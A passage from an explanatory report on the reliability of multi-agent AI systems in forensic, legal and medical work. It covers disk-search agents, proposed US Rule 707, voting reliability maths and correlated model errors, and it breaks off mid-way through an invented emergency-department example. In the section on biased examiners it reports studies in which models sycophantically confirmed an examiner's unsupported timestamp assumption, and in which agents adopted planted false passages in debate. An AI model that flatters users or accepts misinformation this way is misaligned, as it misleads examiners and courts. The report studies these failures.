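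The Maryland figures are not a general error rate for pathologists. The National Academies note that biased testimony prompted the audit and that it is the only one of its kind. Deaths under restraint are also unusually contentious, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the Chinese experts in FEAT's data were wrong. Pathologists probably agree far more often on a drowning or a burst aneurysm, but FEAT's test has only one reference report per case, so it can't show how much they agree. The grading by Fu and colleagues can't show this either, because their two pathologists saw the official opinion and didn't determine the cause of death themselves. They agreed well (kappa 0.67 to 0.82) on how closely the models' conclusions matched the official ones.

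Laboratory evidence provides an independent standard for checking the cause of some deaths. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with biologically confirmed causes of death among children in six African countries. *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample, 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone, but used physicians' judgements as the comparison. A tissue sample can confirm malaria, but it can't establish whether somebody fell or was pushed, or whether an accident tore an aorta that was already diseased.

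For those questions, the best available standard is probably the conclusions of several pathologists who examine the same file separately and record their findings before discussing it. If they agree with one another on 85% of cases, a system that agrees with each of them on 85% is performing about as well as a colleague by that measure. The first place to look for the system's mistakes would be the cases where it disagrees with a unanimous panel.

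## Digital evidence, biased examiners and the courts' tests for machine output

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, phones and networks, including messages, location records, browsing history, file timestamps and system logs. It allows stricter tests of agents than forensic pathology does, because testers can plant a known word in a deleted file and check whether a system finds it, while nobody can plant a known cause of death in a real case. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, explain that investigators otherwise sift through enormous volumes of this material by hand. Sparing them that work is the main appeal of language models.

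### Agents that search a seized disk

Examiners normally work on an exact copy of a disk, or disk image, so that the original stays unchanged. Fernando, Hussain and Jayathilaka (2025), in *Enhancing Digital Forensics Investigation Process through Large Language Model*, a dissertation from the University of Colombo, built a multi-agent system that searches such images with The Sleuth Kit, a free set of forensic commands. An investigator might ask it which deleted files mention a certain name:

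- The chat manager receives the question and assigns the work.
- The task translation agent splits the question into steps.
- The code-writing agent turns each step into a Sleuth Kit command or a short script. It retrieves the official documentation first, because the model alone got some commands wrong.
- The executor runs the code in an isolated environment. If the code fails, the agents can revise it and try again.
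- The reporter writes up the results.

An advantage of this design is that ordinary software does the searching. A saved command should return the same results from the same image every time, and an opposing expert can rerun it without a language model.

The team tested the system on two disk images from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The images contain known words in live files, deleted files and unallocated space, which is disk space marked as free that may still hold old data. The agents worked without human help and ran on Llama 3.3, a Meta model that has since been superseded. The team ran each search once.

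| Search | Items to find | Found | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Word in upper or lower case | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Whole words only | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Both of two words (AND) | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Either of two words (OR) | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| One word but not another (NOT) | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Accented letters in different encodings | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Right-to-left script, such as Arabic | 19 | 7 | 0 |
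| Variants of a word, such as "knives" for "knife" | 97 | 4 | 3 |
| Hexadecimal code | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Averaged over the ten searches, precision was about 65% and recall 28.7%. These averages weight each search equally, which makes the system look better than the totals do. Across all ten, it found only 49 of the 244 items (20%), and 38 of its 87 results were false. The search for word variants accounts for nearly half of the misses, but recall would be only 31% without it.

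Three different searches each returned four correct and three false results, and the AND and OR searches each returned 14 false ones. These matching counts may mean that the agents ran nearly the same command for different questions, which someone could check in the trace.

Single models had done much worse on this type of test. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.043, compared with 0.366 for the Colombo system. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the single models had no chance to correct their code. Nobody tested a single model with the same documentation, tools and retries, so dividing the work among agents may not have contributed to the gain.

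For an investigation, the low recall matters at least as much as the false results. An examiner can identify a false result by opening the file, but has no file to check when the agents miss an item. A report of "no results" looks the same whether the disk contains nothing relevant or the agents wrote a bad command. If the missed item is a deleted message that supports the suspect's alibi, the defence may never learn it exists.

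Users may not notice this weakness. Two practitioners from the university's own forensic centre rated the system's accuracy 3 and 4 out of 5, and both rated their likelihood of adopting it 5 out of 5. Other practitioners may be less enthusiastic. Fernando and colleagues cite a survey in which many made little use of the AI features in their existing tools because they found them hard to use, distrusted the results or lacked training.

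*CHARLIE* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for forensic documents that runs entirely on the laboratory's own computers and allows only a controlled set of internal operations, partly to make its results reproducible. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Cyber-Sleuth, an agent system that uses recorded network traffic and system logs to identify the service under attack and the known weakness involved, and to determine whether the attack succeeded. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) proposes scoring such systems on precision, recall and how well they preserve the chain of custody, the record of who handled the evidence and how.

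### When the examiner expects an answer

Contextual bias is the influence of background information on an examiner's reading of the evidence. An examiner who knows that detectives already have a confession may look harder for traces that fit it. In an experiment Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror reported in 2021, 53 digital examiners searched the same evidence with different background information. Those whose information suggested the suspect was innocent recorded the fewest traces.

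Language models can have a similar weakness, called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Devharsh Trivedi examined it in *When the Tool Agrees with You* (*Journal of Cybersecurity, Digital Forensics and Jurisprudence*, 2026). According to a summary in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), Trivedi gave several models an examiner's interpretation of last-access timestamps, which record when somebody last opened a file. The interpretation assumed, without support, that Windows 10 stops updating these timestamps by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation without challenging the assumption, even though they had the knowledge to do so.

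Such an assumption could decide a case. Suppose a file's last-access date is in March and the prosecution claims that the suspect opened it in May. The March date is evidence against the claim if the computer was updating last-access dates, but not otherwise. A checking agent that agrees with the examiner adds no support unless it has looked up how that computer was set.

Models also agree more with a user whose opinion comes last, as Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) found in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*. In a forensic system, a detective's comment on a finished draft would come last, as did the comment that led FEAT to strengthen its opinion about the ruptured aorta.

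### A false statement among three agents

Becker and colleagues measured how far a false statement spreads when no agent is trying to deceive the others. The agents answered questions about common sense, general knowledge and the morality of everyday actions, and none of the tasks was forensic. But the researchers list forensic decisions among the settings where such errors could do harm, and Becker also works at the criminal police office of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

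The researchers tested three models that anyone can download and run: Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, three copies of the same model discussed a question for up to five rounds. The researchers gave a short passage supporting a wrong answer to none, one, two or all three of the copies, without warning that it might be false. For comparison, they also took a majority vote of three copies that answered separately, with the same number receiving the passage.

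For a model working alone, a false passage relevant to the question reduced accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Unrelated passages usually reduced it by at most 6 points.

When one agent in three had the false passage, it gave the intended wrong answer in the first round of 30% to 64% of the debates. Agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other agent they disagreed with. The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, which gave them more occasions to switch. Its answer was adopted in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

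With one misinformed agent in the group of three, discussion was never significantly better than the simple vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents settled the debate by voting. The group's protection came from the two agents that had not received the passage. When all three had received it, accuracy fell by 14 to 47 points compared with a debate among uninformed agents. Discussion then beat the simple vote in most cases, by up to 24 points, but the group still did worse than one uninformed model.

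The size of these effects probably wouldn't carry over to casework. For the debates, the researchers used only passages that two models had judged to support the wrong answer, and these were much more misleading than the rest.

The simpler of the two remedies tested worked better. A sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had the false passage and voted, and by up to 28 when the last speaker's answer decided. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The other remedy, a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote, changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Becker and colleagues point out that its list arrived after the agents had stated their answers. A forensic system would therefore do better to check the case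 summary before any agent relies on it.

### Withholding irrelevant context

The usual remedy for contextual bias in human examiners is to separate the roles. One person reads the whole case file and gives the examiner only what the examination requires. An examiner searching a phone, for example, may need two telephone numbers and a range of dates, but does not need to know that the suspect has confessed. The examiner records the findings before learning anything else about the case.

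The same separation would help in a multi-agent system. If a detective's mistaken theory goes into a summary that every agent receives, the system is in the same position as Becker's three misinformed agents, and a vote can't correct the error. If only the planner receives the summary, the agents that search and interpret can still reach a different answer.

Shared memory makes it much harder to shield agents from biasing information. The software behind the Colombo system stored all the agents' messages and fed the growing history back to the model, so one mention of a confession could reach every agent. Fernando and colleagues found that the agents became erratic as the history grew. To save space, the researchers added two agents that read the retrieved documentation and passed on only a short extract. A similar filter could remove the detective's theory.

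Bias can also enter through the question. "Find the messages in which he threatened her" presents the threat as a fact. A planner could rewrite this as a request for every message between two numbers in a given fortnight, and a separate agent could then classify the messages without being told who the suspect is. But agents need some context. One that hasn't been given the local slang for a drug will miss messages that use it, and the Colombo system already missed far too much. A laboratory could release such details in stages and record in the trace when each agent received them.

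Agents have one advantage over human examiners in that a laboratory can test them for bias on the case itself. It can run the same evidence with and without the detective's theory and compare the findings. It would need to run each version several times, since two runs may differ by chance.

### Error rates, updates and changing answers

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show that it will help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have also considered whether the method has been tested and published, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

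A multi-agent system's error rate depends on the task. In the Colombo test, every result of the whole-word search was right and every result of the AND search was wrong, so the average precision of 65% describes neither. A judge needs the figure for the type of search used in the case. If a party relies on something being absent from the disk, that figure should be recall, the share of relevant items that the search finds.

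The figure also applies to only one version of the system, so it is no longer valid if a supplier replaces the model. A laboratory can control when the model changes by running a fixed model on its own computers. It should also record the instructions, tools and reference documents, because a change to any of them could alter the commands that the agents write.

A system can also produce different results each time it runs. Suppose it finds a deleted message in 80% of its runs. If the runs are independent, two runs on the same image will disagree about the message 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the prosecution and the defence could honestly report different results. Combining the results of three runs would reduce the chance of missing the message to 0.8%, but it would also include any false results from all three. A party could also repeat the search until it got a favourable result,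 so the court should receive the results of every run.

An examiner who testifies needs to explain how a result was produced. For a search, the examiner can present the saved command and its output. This is much harder when an agent has interpreted the evidence, for example by concluding from several timestamps that the suspect used the computer on a certain night. The examiner then has to defend each step personally, and cannot do so by saying that the agents agreed.

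### Validation under the UK code and ISO/IEC 17025

Accepted standards already exist for forensic methods in general. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. It requires organisations to validate a method before using it in casework. They must set out what users need, set acceptance criteria before testing, test the method against those criteria and document the outcome. A breach doesn't automatically exclude the evidence, but a court may take it into account.

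The code relies heavily on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Under the standard, a laboratory that changes a validated method must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. Replacing the model behind an agent would very likely require revalidation.

A laboratory could limit this burden by using agents only to propose searches, which an examiner then reviews and runs with a validated tool. The examiner would catch many false results and could testify about the search in the usual way. But the laboratory would still have to test how much evidence the proposed searches miss.

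### The stalled US rule on machine output

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on an AI system. Furman (2026), who chairs the federal judiciary's committee on evidence, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee is worried about AI output offered without an expert. The witness might have merely "pressed the button" and have no idea how the system works. For example, a police officer could present a multi-agent system's report on a phone's contents. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same four requirements as expert testimony.

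Public comment on the proposal was mixed, according to Furman, and the committee then revised the text. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side.

Under the draft's accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established, though an expert could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. The Colombo system would fail on that evidence, while a system that saves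 every command and passes tests on similar devices would have a much better chance.

Supporters say the need already exists. The American College of Trial Lawyers argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

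Opponents of proposed Rule 707 disagree about what is wrong with it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the American Association for Justice's objection that the published version could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics fear that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy parties. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the text would increase the amount of unreliable evidence admitted.

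The claim that the proposed rule is redundant is weakest for the police officer with a printed report, because no expert testifies and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. In response to the fear that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revised draft also partly addresses that fear by normally requiring an expert. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because a defendant who can't afford an expert may be unable to challenge the prosecution's system or offer results from another one.

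In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and the judiciary's Standing Committee agreed in June. The committee planned to hear from technical and legal experts in October, including on whether it needs a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule takes effect, a party that offers machine output without an expert may have to satisfy only the rules on authenticity, which set a significantly lower threshold than Rule 702.

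## Does adding agents make a system more reliable?

A court asking for a multi-agent system's error rate, or a hospital deciding whether to use the system, needs a figure for the whole system, but developers often have test results only for its parts. Tunctürk and colleagues show how to estimate the whole system's reliability from such results, and they test whether three agents that vote are more reliable than one, as is commonly assumed. In their example, voting protected against errors by the two weaker agents but was not clearly more reliable than the best agent alone.

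### Three agents reading the same page

The example comes from chemistry, but many tasks in medicine and law also require a system to extract facts from a document for somebody to act on. A pipeline takes a chemical's structure and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. A research agent finds the agency's web page, a capture agent turns the page into images, and a safety agent reads the hazard statements from the images.

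Tunctürk and colleagues replaced the single safety agent with three, which ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Qwen model is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. Newer models have since replaced all three. The system keeps each hazard statement that at least two agents report, an arrangement engineers call triple modular redundancy.

Each agent read saved pages for nine substances, ten times each. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed hazard statements. No agent failed on the two substances with a single statement. On the seven with several, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

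An estimate from so few tests depends partly on what the assessor assumed beforehand. Bayesian statistics makes that assumption explicit by treating it like earlier test results. If the assumption is worth α failures and β successes, and the agent then fails f times in n runs, its estimated failure probability is

(α + f) ÷ (α + β + n).

Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs. Starting from an assumption equivalent to one extra failure and one extra success gives an estimated failure rate of 8/71, or 11.3%. Assuming one extra failure and nine extra successes gives 8/79, or 10.1%. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so Tunctürk and colleagues try many and report the lowest and highest estimates, which for Gemini are 10.2% and 12.9%. Their full method also links the two groups of substances, so failures in one group raise the estimates for the other. As a result, Qwen's highest estimate for the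 single-hazard substances is 13.7%, although it never failed on them. These ranges reflect only the choice of assumption. The real uncertainty is larger because the test cases may have been unusually easy or hard.

The operational profile then determines how much each group counts. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of cases would have one hazard statement and 80% would have several, but an organisation with a usage log could estimate these shares. If m of M logged cases belong to a group, and the prior assumption has the weight of s cases, the group's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With s = 2, a log with 8 such cases out of 10 gives a range of 67% to 83%, and 800 out of 1,000 narrows it to about 80%. The organisation would also have to group cases by something it knows in advance. It couldn't use the number of hazard statements, because that is part of the answer,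 just as a hospital can't sort arriving patients by their final diagnosis.

### From three agents to one system

A fault tree sets out which combinations of failures make a whole system fail. Here, the system fails if the voting component fails or if at least two of the three agents do. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related events, turns this logic into a number. If the agents fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that at least two fail is

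Φ = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

If the voting component fails with probability v, the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

Tunctürk and colleagues set v at 0.001. For the substances with several hazards, the highest estimates are 0.0260 for GPT-5-mini, 0.1291 for Gemini and 0.4369 for Qwen. These give Φ = 0.0682 and a system failure probability of 0.0691. The same steps give 0.0336 for the single-hazard substances, so the highest estimate for the assumed mix of cases is

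0.2 × 0.0336 + 0.8 × 0.0691 = 0.0620.

The result is a range because every agent's failure probability is a range. A worse agent can only make the vote worse, so using all the lowest estimates gives one end of the range, 0.0357, and using all the highest gives the other.

| Configuration | Failures, several hazards | Estimated failure probability, all cases | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
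|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini alone | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen alone | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

Most of the vote's calculated failure probability comes from cases where Gemini and Qwen both fail and outvote GPT-5-mini. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a vote with the best single agent, not the average one. Voting is still useful when an organisation can't tell which agent is best, because it protects against relying on a weak one.

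In the actual runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The exception occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The other two agents then had to agree, and one left out a hazard statement. The calculation did not include this fallback rule, so a hospital should also test what its system does when an agent fails to answer.

The 70 runs are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only nine substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen failed every time on three others. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in at least 7 of the 70 runs. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the vote's range widened to 4.8–40.7% and GPT-5-mini's to 0.4–33.5%. Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better.

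### Errors that a vote can't correct

The test gave the safety agents the right page. In use, the research agent might open the page for the wrong substance, and all three safety agents could then read it correctly and agree on the wrong hazards. If the research agent makes this mistake with probability u and nobody downstream notices, the failure probability becomes

u + (1 − u)θ,

where θ is the vote's own failure probability. With u = 0.05 and θ = 0.062, the total is about 11%. It could never fall below 5%, however many agents read the page. To correct such errors, the agents must search separately or check the original source.

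The voting component sets a similar minimum on the error rate. If it fails in 5% of cases, the vote's error range rises to 8.3–10.8%, which is little better than Gemini alone. At 10%, the vote is worse than Gemini. Software that counts votes should rarely fail, but many multi-agent systems use a language model to merge the answers. The audit of medical consultations found that such models often defer to an agent because of its role.

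Tunctürk and colleagues also tested the assumption that the agents fail independently by varying the share of the best agent's failures that affect all three agents at once. Even at 100%, the highest estimate of the vote's failure probability rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This small rise offers limited reassurance, because GPT-5-mini rarely failed and so had few failures to share. The calculation also leaves out weaknesses shared only by Gemini and Qwen. If Gemini failed only where Qwen also failed, the vote's failure probability on the substances with several hazards would rise from 4–7% to about 10–14%, no better than Gemini alone.

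### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies is the usual way to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap by comparing 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

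Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A model that grades others tends to inflate the scores of less accurate models, because it marks the wrong answers it shares with them as correct.

Li and colleagues use the 60% figure as an estimate of the correlation between agents' errors (r = 0.6), but it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models that each err independently on 15% of questions would both be wrong on only 2.25% of them, and could still choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. An organisation can measure the correlation by testing its agents separately on the same cases. Two agents that each err on 15% of cases would both be wrong on about 23 in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and on about 99 if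 the correlation were 0.6.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same option and were marked wrong, but in six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. When nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official answer is therefore worth checking, though it was correct on most of the 160 questions.

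More recent evidence is limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently, so an agent's confidence would not have exposed the mistake. But one comparison was based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its excess agreement was not statistically significant.

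These studies used exam-style questions, so they don't measure how strongly models' errors correlate in diagnosis, legal research or forensic work. They do show that models from different companies can't be assumed to make independent errors.

### What "error amplification" measures

A vote is only one way to combine agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. It covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, and each arrangement had the same tools and roughly the same total computation. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and making objects in Minecraft, but none were medical, legal or forensic. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

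The study's most striking claim is that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator coordinates them. The figures don't mean that these systems fail 17 or 4 times as often. A single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so a system could not fail even twice as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues define this amplification as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, estimated from the text in the traces. The failure rates themselves differ much less:

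| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | "Amplification" in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Another component joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them, so this arrangement wasn't a vote either, and the result doesn't count against Tunctürk's design. Amplification also had no significant relationship with success after the researchers accounted for other features of the systems.

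The type of task mattered much more. An orchestrator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every multi-agent arrangement did worse, the lowest at 17.0%. Legal research that divides into separate questions may resemble the financial task, while a diagnosis in which each result determines the next test may be closer to Minecraft.

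The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. The benefit tended to disappear once the single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. Any system accurate enough for clinical use should be well above that level, though the threshold may differ for medical tasks.

Mixing models did not solve the problem. In a small test on web research, orchestrator-led teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of strong models alone. Mixing models can therefore lower performance if it brings in weaker agents, as Qwen's effect on the vote also suggests.

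### Estimating risk from a trace

A reliability estimate for the whole system doesn't identify which individual answers are likely to be wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to identify them from the trace of a finished run.

The method starts with a score, b, based on signs of uncertainty in an agent's own output. It then examines each message the agent received and how the agent responded to it. From past runs with known answers, it has learned two adjustments for such an exchange: δ₀ applies if the sender was right and δ₁ if the sender was wrong. Since the truth is unknown, it combines them according to the sender's estimated risk, r:

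adjustment = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁.

It adds the adjustments for all incoming messages to b, converts the total to a probability, and uses that probability as the agent's own risk when it assesses the next agent.

Suppose b is −1, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 1.5. The receiver's risk from b alone is 27%. It falls to 21% if the sender's risk is 10% and rises to 52% if the sender's risk is 80%. The adjustment for a wrong sender, δ₁, can also be negative, for example when the receiver has noticed and corrected the mistake.

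Ganguly and colleagues measured how well the risk scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the method scored 0.69 to 0.79 with the largest model tested and 0.49 to 0.53 with the smallest. Carrying risk through several steps of a pipeline raised the average AUROC by only 0.024. An earlier method, which assumes that an upstream mistake can only increase risk, sometimes did slightly better.

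A clinic could use such scores to choose which cases a doctor reviews first, but even with an AUROC of 0.79, many wrong answers get low scores. The method works only after the agents have finished, so it can't prevent actions they take while running. The researchers tested only systems of four agents running on small Qwen3 models. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated. The adjustments describe associations, so they can't prove that one agent caused another's mistake.

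### MedJUDGE's limits on error

Once an organisation has an estimate, it must still decide how much error is acceptable. Li and colleagues propose ceilings in MedJUDGE, their framework for language models that check other models' medical output. The last column of the table below shows how accurate each stage of a three-stage pipeline would have to be to stay under the ceiling, if errors are independent and no stage corrects another.

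| Risk tier | Use | Ceiling for the whole system | Ceiling for each of three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Research and education | 30% | 11.2% |
| B | Clinical support that a person must verify | 10% | 3.5% |
| C | Output that directly informs patient care | 5% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues derive the 30% ceiling from how often doctors disagree, and lower it for the other tiers. They say all three figures need testing before anyone treats them as standards. The ceilings also don't account for how severe the errors are.

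Li and colleagues recommend chaining no more than three evaluation stages unless the developer can justify a longer chain. A pipeline within that limit can still be too unreliable. In their example, three stages with a 15% error rate each produce at least one error in 39% of cases, which is above even the ceiling for research use. A majority vote among three judges with that same error rate is wrong in 6.1% of cases if they err independently, which satisfies tier B, but in 11.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which does not. Li and colleagues give 5.7% instead of 6.1% because their calculation leaves out the cases in which all three judges are wrong.

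The text on shared errors in a chain also wrongly says that correlation increases the chance of at least one error. The formula reduces that chance, from 39% to about 19% in the same example. This direction is correct, because stages that fail on the same patients affect fewer patients in total. An organisation should correct the text before relying on it for the audit MedJUDGE requires.

The audit itself is sensible. For tiers B and C, the organisation measures each judge's errors on expert-labelled cases, estimates how often judges fail together, and calculates the whole system's error. It then looks for cases that could defeat every judge, such as rare diseases and unusual symptoms, and explains in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable.

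### How many cases without a failure are enough

The most direct evidence comes from testing the complete system. As with the reviews of Utah's prescription renewals, the question is how many independent cases, n, the system must handle without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p, the chance of such a run at a failure rate of p must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

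For small p, the solution is approximately n = 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure during the test increases the number of cases needed by more than half:

| Claimed failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

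The cases must be independent and drawn from the operational profile. GPT-5-mini's 70 correct runs were ten runs on each of seven substances, so they count as seven cases and support only a failure rate below 35%. Correct runs on 70 different substances would have supported a rate below 4.2%. Only cases of the type named in the claim count. For example, supporting a claim that a system misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks requires testing it on 299 heart attacks without a miss. If one chest pain patient in twenty has a heart attack, a hospital would need about 6,000 chest pain patients to find that many.

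Such testing becomes impossible for very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

When an organisation replaces a model, it has to start counting test cases again because the earlier ones are evidence about a different system. It cannot assume that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in reliability despite much larger gains in accuracy. If the organisation replaces one agent in a panel, it can keep the individual results for the others, but it has to measure again how often the agents fail together.

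A change in the mix of cases can undermine a claim about reliability even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system fails on 0.05% of routine cases and 2% of difficult ones. If 2% of cases are difficult, its overall failure rate is 0.089%, just below one in 1,000. If difficult cases rise to 10%, the rate becomes 0.245%. An organisation that has recorded results separately for each type of case can recalculate the total with the new proportions, but it needs new tests for any type it has rarely seen. An organisation that has kept only an overall count has to start counting again.

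When the count restarts, the organisation can sometimes run the new model on stored cases with known answers instead of finding 3,000 new patients or case files. The stored cases must still match the current mix of cases. If developers have used them to adjust the system, good results may show only that it has learned to handle those cases. The organisation therefore has to keep some stored cases hidden from the developers.

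## Hazard analysis, safety cases and legal duties before deployment

A long run of cases without a failure is evidence of how often a system fails, but not of how badly a failure could hurt a patient or whether anyone would notice in time. Hazard analysis covers these questions. The hospital lists the ways the system could cause harm, traces how each could happen, and decides what would stop it. The results can go into a safety case. The law in England and the European Union requires some of this work.

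### How safe agents can form an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which a multi-agent system can fail even when one organisation controls all its agents. Three of them are error propagation, correlated errors among agents built on similar models, and false consensus. The other three arise from how the agents work together:

- Communication failures: agents misread, ignore or lose parts of one another's messages.
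- Deficient theory of mind: an agent acts on a wrong assumption about what another agent knows or will do.
- Mixed motives: agents with separate targets work against each other. In a hospital, one might try to free beds while another tries to prevent readmissions.

They therefore warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In one of their invented examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. A publicity agent takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. Testing either agent alone could easily have missed the problem, because it arose from the two agents understanding "stable" differently.

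The guide covers only how to identify failures and estimate their likelihood. It leaves the organisation to assess severity and choose remedies, because both depend on the setting.

### A misread unit in an emergency department

In this invented example, a hospital uses a pipeline to help emergency doctors with patients who have chest pain. A results agent summarises laboratory reports, a diagnosis agent ranks the possible causes, a checking agent reviews this work, and a planning agent drafts a recommendation. A doctor signs off on every recommendation.

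One of the blood tests measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The hospital's laboratory reports it in nanograms per litre (ng/L), and its doctors treat anything above 14 ng/L as a warning sign. A patient arrives with a scanned report from another hospital, which uses micrograms per litre (µg/L). The result is 0.060 µg/L, which equals 60 ng/L and is more than four times the limit. The results agent copies the number but adds the laboratory's usual unit, writing "0.060 ng/L".

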